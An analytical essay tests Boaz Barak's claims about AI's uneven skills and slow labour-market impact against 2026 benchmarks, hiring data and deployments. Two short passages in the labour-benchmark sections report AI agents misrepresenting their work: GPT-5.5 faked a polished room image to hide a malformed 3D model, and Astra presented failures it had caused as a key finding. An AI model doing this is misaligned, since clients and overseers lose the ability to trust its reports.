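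The gap between getting the numbers right and writing an acceptable paper also varies by model. Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right in 31.5% of its attempts but passed only 8.3%, so roughly three-quarters of its correct results came with an unacceptable paper. Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 45.8% and passed 27.4%, so about two-fifths of its correct results had the same problem.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar unevenness in the company's own work. The company's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Such code may be harder for everybody, but OpenAI's engineers do write it, so the agents are still well short of the people who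 now have the job.

According to an argument drawn from *AI 2027*, a model with uneven skills is enough for runaway progress if it is strong at the skills that drive AI research. OpenAI's figures bear on this argument because they show uneven skills within AI research, and even within programming, which is supposed to be what models do best.

### One number for each model

Barak's claim that no single number measures general intelligence has a serious difficulty. Ho and colleagues, whose estimate of algorithmic progress came up earlier, fitted exactly such a number. They gave each model one capability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

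expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above it should score 88%. In practice, a model that is better at one thing is usually better at most others. If skills were as unrelated as the "silicon humans" argument can make them sound, a formula like this would fit badly, because a model's results on some benchmarks would help little in predicting its results on the rest.

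Barak himself came to a similar view in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, where he gave each model a single skill level, like a chess rating. He was struck by how well an S-shaped curve fitted METR's results, and noted that models almost always succeed on tasks below a certain length. Bizarre failures on easy tasks should therefore be rare, at least in software engineering, where METR's evidence is strongest.

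A single scale for models is nevertheless compatible with enormous gaps between models and people. In this invented example the scores are points on a scale with no upper limit:

| Skill | Older model | Newer model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a set calculation | 75 | 95 | 50 |
| Recalling the literature | 65 | 85 | 40 |
| Choosing a problem | 25 | 45 | 80 |
| Checking one's own work | 15 | 35 | 70 |
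| Average | 45 | 65 | 60 |

The newer model scores 20 points higher on every skill. Adding each skill's offset (30, 20, −20 or −30 points) to a model's average reproduces all eight of the models' scores exactly. The same method predicts scores of 90, 80, 40 and 30 for the person, whose average is 60, but each prediction is wrong by 40 points. The common factor describes only how models differ from one another, because the fit included no people.

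For the same reason, such a scale measures how hard a benchmark is for models. If every model is bad at Connect Four, the fit rates Connect Four as a hard test and doesn't show that the weakness is odd. METR's data is stronger evidence against Barak because it measures difficulty by how long tasks take people.

Barak's prediction also depends on the pace of progress. In the table, the newer model has passed the person on average but is still worse at two of the four skills, so the two are incomparable in Barak's sense. If each generation adds another 20 points to every skill, the model two generations later will beat the person at everything, even though its best and worst skills will still be 60 points apart. Incomparability can therefore end even if skills stay uneven indefinitely. Barak expected it to last a long time, but effective compute has grown far faster than he assumed, so it should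 end sooner unless the weak skills improve much more slowly than the strong ones.

*FrontierPhysics* gives some idea of how quickly a weak area can improve. In OpenAI's Sol line of models, the pass rate rose from 7.1% for GPT-5.6 to 14.3% for GPT-6 and 19.6% for GPT-6.1. Claude Opus rose from 9.5% in version 5 to 27.4% in version 5.5. The margins of error are several points either way, but the skill appears to be improving.

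*On Jaggedness* (2026), a personal essay, argues that the gap between models' best and worst performance is growing, because their best performance keeps improving while every model so far still makes basic mistakes on some tasks. It concludes, consistent with the table, that by the time the worst skill reaches the human level, the average will be far above that level, so anyone who judges AI by its silliest failures will notice its progress late.

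The essay also questions the usual reason for expecting certain human skills to stay ahead of AI, which is that people evolved to be good at what their ancestors needed and AI did not. AI has already caught up at recognising faces, using language and guessing what others think, all of which evolution rewarded. If scientific taste is another skill of that kind, its evolutionary origin is no reason to expect it to stay out of AI's reach. I give this argument some weight against the strong claim, though it shows only that AI could match human taste and doesn't indicate when.

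### Whether a team of models could fill the gaps

In 2023, a LessWrong commenter suggested that several models together might make up for the gaps in one. The commenter was replying to Barak's remark that researchers can't be ranked on a single scale, and argued that since human research teams are diverse, developers could build diverse teams of AI researchers by giving copies of a model different roles and having them debate.

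Barak answered that this would produce a variety of styles but not of capabilities. Telling a model to act as an expert helps on some benchmarks, but the returns diminish quickly, and every simulated expert would still be terrible at tic-tac-toe. GPT-4 could not recognise a winning move even when he told it to play like the leading mathematician Terence Tao. The commenter tried the game with GPT-4's code-running tool switched on, but it didn't help because the model never wrote any code. He still expected prompts with technical texts and worked examples of reasoning to do better than naming a famous person.

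Rada and Lisý gave GPT-5 nano a memory of its own past games, without retraining it. In the plain version, the system credited or blamed every move for the game's final result, and the model ended up drawing 82% of its games against a perfect player. The figure rose to 87% when the system instead reviewed each move after the game and derived general rules from the reviews. Feedback from real games improved a weak skill where a change of persona would not have, but the improvement was modest and the game was tiny.

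A team of models from different companies would have more varied skills than copies of one model. In Chandra and colleagues' physics test, such a team would have done no better than Astra alone. But Astra missed only one problem, which no other agent solved, so the test is weak evidence about teamwork. Repeated attempts look more promising. Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of its individual attempts at the research projects, but passed 44.6% of the projects at least once in three tries. To benefit, a team has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and Astra most often went wrong when checking its own work.

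### Barak's later statements

In January 2025, Barak still described AI models as having an "uneven mixture of capabilities". He wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that their knowledge ranged from middle-school to graduate level, depending on the subject and how far a task was from the training data. He expected them to become superhuman in a growing number of areas within two to four years. Because progress would be a "jagged frontier", he concluded that there would be no period in which an expert AI scientist could solve the safety problem before companies put powerful agents to work everywhere.

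Distance from the training data is a more specific explanation than the one Barak gave in 2023, and it is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. Companies can collect or generate data for tasks their models do badly, if the tasks are valuable enough and someone can tell a good result from a bad one. These gaps should close first where success is easy to check, which fits the fact that calculations improved before research projects.

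By August 2026 Barak had stopped defending any particular gap in AI's mathematical abilities. In *Math after AI* he called AI's ability to help solve problems undeniable, and warned that anyone counting on AI being inherently unable to pose problems, explain results or build theories will be disappointed. He still sees a place for human mathematicians, because he thinks society will need educated people if humans are to keep control of their future. He also considers curiosity-driven research good in itself, and argues that its uses are so hard to foresee that nobody could soon verify whether a community of AI scholars was producing equal value. He believes people will be able to follow what AI discovers, because new abstractions have always let them compress difficult work into something a student can learn.

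None of these reasons depends on AI being worse than people at anything in mathematics. By contrast, Barak's 2023 argument that people would still have a role in intellectual work depended largely on the skills that models lacked.

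## Whether AI has replaced workers

Barak's economic predictions follow from his claim that AI's skills are uneven. A firm can't give a model a whole job if the model is excellent at some parts and poor at others. In *The shape of AGI* he expected large, perhaps radical, productivity gains as firms reorganised their work around what AI does well. He thought this would be slow, and suggested a gap of "a decade or two" between a system being able to do 90% of the tasks in a job and firms using it widely for that job. That is short compared with a 40-year career, so he did not promise workers a smooth transition.

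Barak cited historical support from Bessen, who found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an occupation stays in the census as long as somebody still does it, even if it has lost nine-tenths of its workers. Barak could therefore be right that AI is not a drop-in replacement for workers even if many people lose their jobs to it.

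### Translators and self-driving cars

Barak thought translation was probably the field most ripe for AI to take over. The inputs and outputs are text, training data is plentiful, and Google Translate had been available since 2006. But the journalist Timothy Lee interviewed professional translators and found that the occupation had survived. Hybrid services, in which a person corrects a computer's first draft, were growing quickly. AI might have held back translators' pay, and it still did worse on high-stakes work such as legal documents.

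In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) measured machine translation's effect on jobs by comparing American local labour markets. They found that translator employment had grown more slowly where people used Google Translate more, and estimated a shortfall of about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023. So translation did reorganise as Barak described, but with fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. The study's data mostly predates language models, which translate much better.

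His other example was the self-driving car, which shows how long it can take to get from handling 99% of situations to driving without supervision. By 2010, Google's test cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment, with promising early safety records.

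Barak was right about the delay, but the outcome looks more like replacement than he suggested, because a Waymo car does a taxi driver's main task on ordinary roads with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff still give guidance when the software can't determine what to do, and people still clean and repair the fleet. These jobs are different from driving a taxi, and one remote worker can help many cars.

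Office software faces fewer obstacles because it doesn't require building a fleet and its mistakes are rarely fatal. According to Stanford HAI, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. This adoption isn't deployment in Barak's sense, since someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email counts as a user but still does the same job.

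### Paid projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests whether AI agents can complete paid work from start to finish. It consists of 240 real projects from Upwork freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

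When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the results Anthropic published in November, which were 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

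Some of the rise came from giving the agents more resources. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. In July, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work. At that budget and a 15.8% pass rate, each accepted project could cost up to $950, compared with an average of $633 for the human version. If Fable 5.2 needed the same budget, the maximum would fall to about $360, excluding the cost of checking which projects were acceptable.

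That checking is hard to automate. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The judge had the same trouble operating professional software as the agents it was grading. As long as this is true, a firm that gives projects to AI will need someone who can judge the quality of the work.

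AI does better on OpenAI's GDPval, in which graders compare a model's answers with those of professionals on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that the professionals average 14 years of experience and that in 2025 graders favoured the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten the professionals in 83%. GDPval's instructions are much more detailed than those a freelancer usually gets, which probably explains much of the difference between the results of the two tests.

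Barak's definition of AGI requires above-median work on most tasks in most remote jobs. Based on GDPval alone, one could argue that AI had met it by March. The Remote Labor Index doesn't support that claim yet, though its 41.3% is closer to the human level than it sounds, because parity is nearer 50% than 100%. If a second, equally good freelancer repeated every project, evaluators might prefer the original about half the time.

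Neither test covers a whole job. The Remote Labor Index, for example, leaves out work that involves talking to clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could automate a profession from end to end.

Epoch AI tried something closer to a job by giving models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because work of this quality from an employee would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about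 the models. Physicists found the same weakness in self-checking in Astra's research projects. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

However, Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Hong and her colleagues expect more tasks to follow as models become good enough at each. Barak predicted this reorganisation, but it could continue until people have too few tasks left to make up a job.

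### Why fewer young people are getting hired

The clearest sign that AI has affected employment is among young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was pushing people out of work generally.

Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no drop in total employment in those occupations. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

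Even when AI causes a fall in hiring, the fall doesn't show whether AI replaced workers or firms reorganised around it. Suppose a team has eight senior and two junior members, and AI learns to do 70% of a junior's tasks. The rest of the two junior jobs adds up to 0.6 of one person's work. Split among the seniors, this adds 7.5% to each one's workload, and AI can easily save them that much time on their other tasks. When the juniors leave, the firm doesn't hire new ones. Both junior jobs have then disappeared, but Barak's prediction still holds because no AI system could do a junior's whole job.

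The French combination of less hiring and stable employment fits reorganisation better than replacement. If AI were a drop-in replacement for workers, firms would have as much reason to dismiss existing staff as to stop hiring. But firms often avoid dismissals because they are costly and unpopular, so replacement could also appear first as unfilled vacancies.

Freelance markets are a better test, because clients can stop buying at any time without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release, which is far from replacement. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings became less predictive of who got hired, while their hourly rates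 became more predictive. However, the data ends when the best agents could pass only about 4% of the Remote Labor Index, so it can't show what clients will do now that the figure is ten times higher.

The lower value of credentials makes sense if AI helps weaker workers catch up. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that gains on individual tasks were large but uneven, and that less experienced workers tended to benefit most. That should make beginners more attractive to employers, unless AI is also taking over the simple tasks that employers used to hire them for.

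Some direct evidence of reorganisation comes from OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, which found clients combining tasks in new ways and asking for AI in more kinds of work. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for comparable ones, but Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) points out that hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hired freelancers worked about 41% more hours on AI-related projects, so the larger budgets seem to pay mostly for more work. OpenAI and Upwork both have a commercial interest in positive findings, and the figures are correlations, which don't show that AI caused the difference.

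### More code, but few more products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A formula in Barak's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, simplified from work by the economist Benjamin Jones, helps to explain the difference. If ρ is the share of the work that AI can't do and λ is how much faster it makes the rest, total output rises by a factor of:

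1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

A 180% increase in coding means λ is 2.8. For releases to rise by only 30%, ρ must be about 0.64, so AI doesn't speed up nearly two-thirds of the work of releasing software. Even if coding became instant, releases would rise by only about 56%. This is a rough illustration, because more code isn't the same as more useful code, but it shows how a large gain on one task can produce a much smaller gain overall.

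By the same logic, Barak calculated that fully automating the software industry, about 2% of GDP, would by itself raise GDP by only about 2% in this model. He put all cognitive labour at 30% of GDP or more, and fully automating a 30% share could raise GDP by about 42%. The gain could be larger if AI also made other industries more productive, for instance by speeding up scientific research.

Reorganisation can also delay the gains. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which measured productivity stagnates at first after a new general-purpose technology arrives, then rises in the long run. Firms spend the early years on training and new ways of working, and these costs appear in the statistics before the benefits do. By March 2026 the benefits may have begun to appear. Imas's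 *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reported signs of AI's effect in newly revised US figures and noted that the economist Jason Furman had come to agree. Barak's prediction of large gains therefore looks plausible, though the aggregate evidence is recent and could still change.

### Jobs that depend on trust

Barak thought police officers, lawyers, civil servants and political leaders were safer than most workers, and that AI might never take over their jobs, because such work requires judgment and wisdom at least as much as intelligence. He argued that voters care more about whether a politician shares their values than about competence. Before an AI could do these jobs, researchers would have to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems act on the values people want them to have) and then convince the public that they had solved it.

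A LessWrong commenter replied that the deployment could happen without alignment, which is necessary only for it to be a good idea. The relevant people just have to think it is a good idea, and they could be wrong. A misaligned system might even be better at persuading them.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI assistant on the government's online services portal, and put it in charge of public procurement. He said it would rid government tenders of corruption. Nobody had solved the alignment problem by then, so the appointment supports the commenter. But it is weak evidence that AI can replace a minister, because the decree made Rama responsible for Diella. Although Diella can't take a bribe, it also still depends on the people who build it and choose its data.

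Voters have been less willing. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman stood as "AI Steve", promising to let an AI system and its users shape his policies, and got 179 votes. Elections give the public the veto that Barak was counting on, but most civil servants and police officers are appointed, so the public has no such veto over them. An official can also keep the post but give up much of the judgment involved by signing whatever an AI drafts.

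Barak now presents the matter more as a choice than a forecast. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) he writes that AI "should serve humanity, not lead it", and that the democratic process should settle which government decisions AI makes. He wants oversight bodies to use AI heavily, because officials can't hide wrongdoing from AI in a large volume of documents.

### How quickly the remaining tasks could go

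The LessWrong commenter who expected drop-in replacements by the end of the 2020s wrote, "Not at first, but eventually they will be!" Barak's own November 2025 calculation shows how that could happen.

He assumed that the share of tasks taking a person at least a time T is proportional to 1/T, so half as many tasks take at least two hours as take at least one. If AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, each doubling of the horizon halves the share of tasks left for people. If the horizon doubles every six months, an industry goes from half automated to 31/32 automated, or about 97%, in two years.

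He also treated AI as a supply of new workers. If both the number added each year and their quality double annually, the effective labour added grows fourfold a year. Starting from 100,000 workers, AI would then become the main source of labour in the United States within a decade. On these figures, though, AI would pass the US labour force of about 160 million in under six years. Even if quality never improved, the doubling in numbers alone would take AI past that total in about ten years.

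Barak called the assumption behind the two-year figure "extremely aggressive", because it is based only on what AI can do, not on how slowly firms adopt it. Over the past 80 years, automation has advanced roughly linearly, by a few percentage points of tasks at a time. He thought it might be more reasonable to assume that AI takes over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, going from half of tasks to 97% takes about 29 years instead of two.

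Recent progress on the Remote Labor Index has been closer to the faster rate. Between July and November 2026, the share of projects that the best model failed fell from 84% to 59%. If that continued, the failure share would halve about every eight months, and the best model's success rate would rise from 50% to 97% in a little over two and a half years. Two results from different models are a poor basis for a trend, and the last few projects may be much harder than the rest. But the results make the fast assumption seem less far-fetched as a description of capability.

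Barak still expects adoption to lag behind capability. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he expected the economic impact of AGI to take significantly longer than the technical achievement, and to vary between industries depending on their regulation and tolerance for error. But his 2025 calculation mostly contradicts the idea that AI's weaker skills will keep people in most jobs for long, because in it AI goes from doing half of tasks to nearly all of them within a few years.

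By July 2026 Barak treated large job losses as a real possibility. In one of his scenarios for how AI could go badly, they come first and are followed by a public backlash. He argues that any massive economic effect of AI would also bring massive growth, which could pay for a stronger social safety net. He also argues that voters would force the government to act if most of them suffered. A stronger safety net would protect people's incomes even if AI could do their jobs, but only if governments remain democratic and choose to share the gains.
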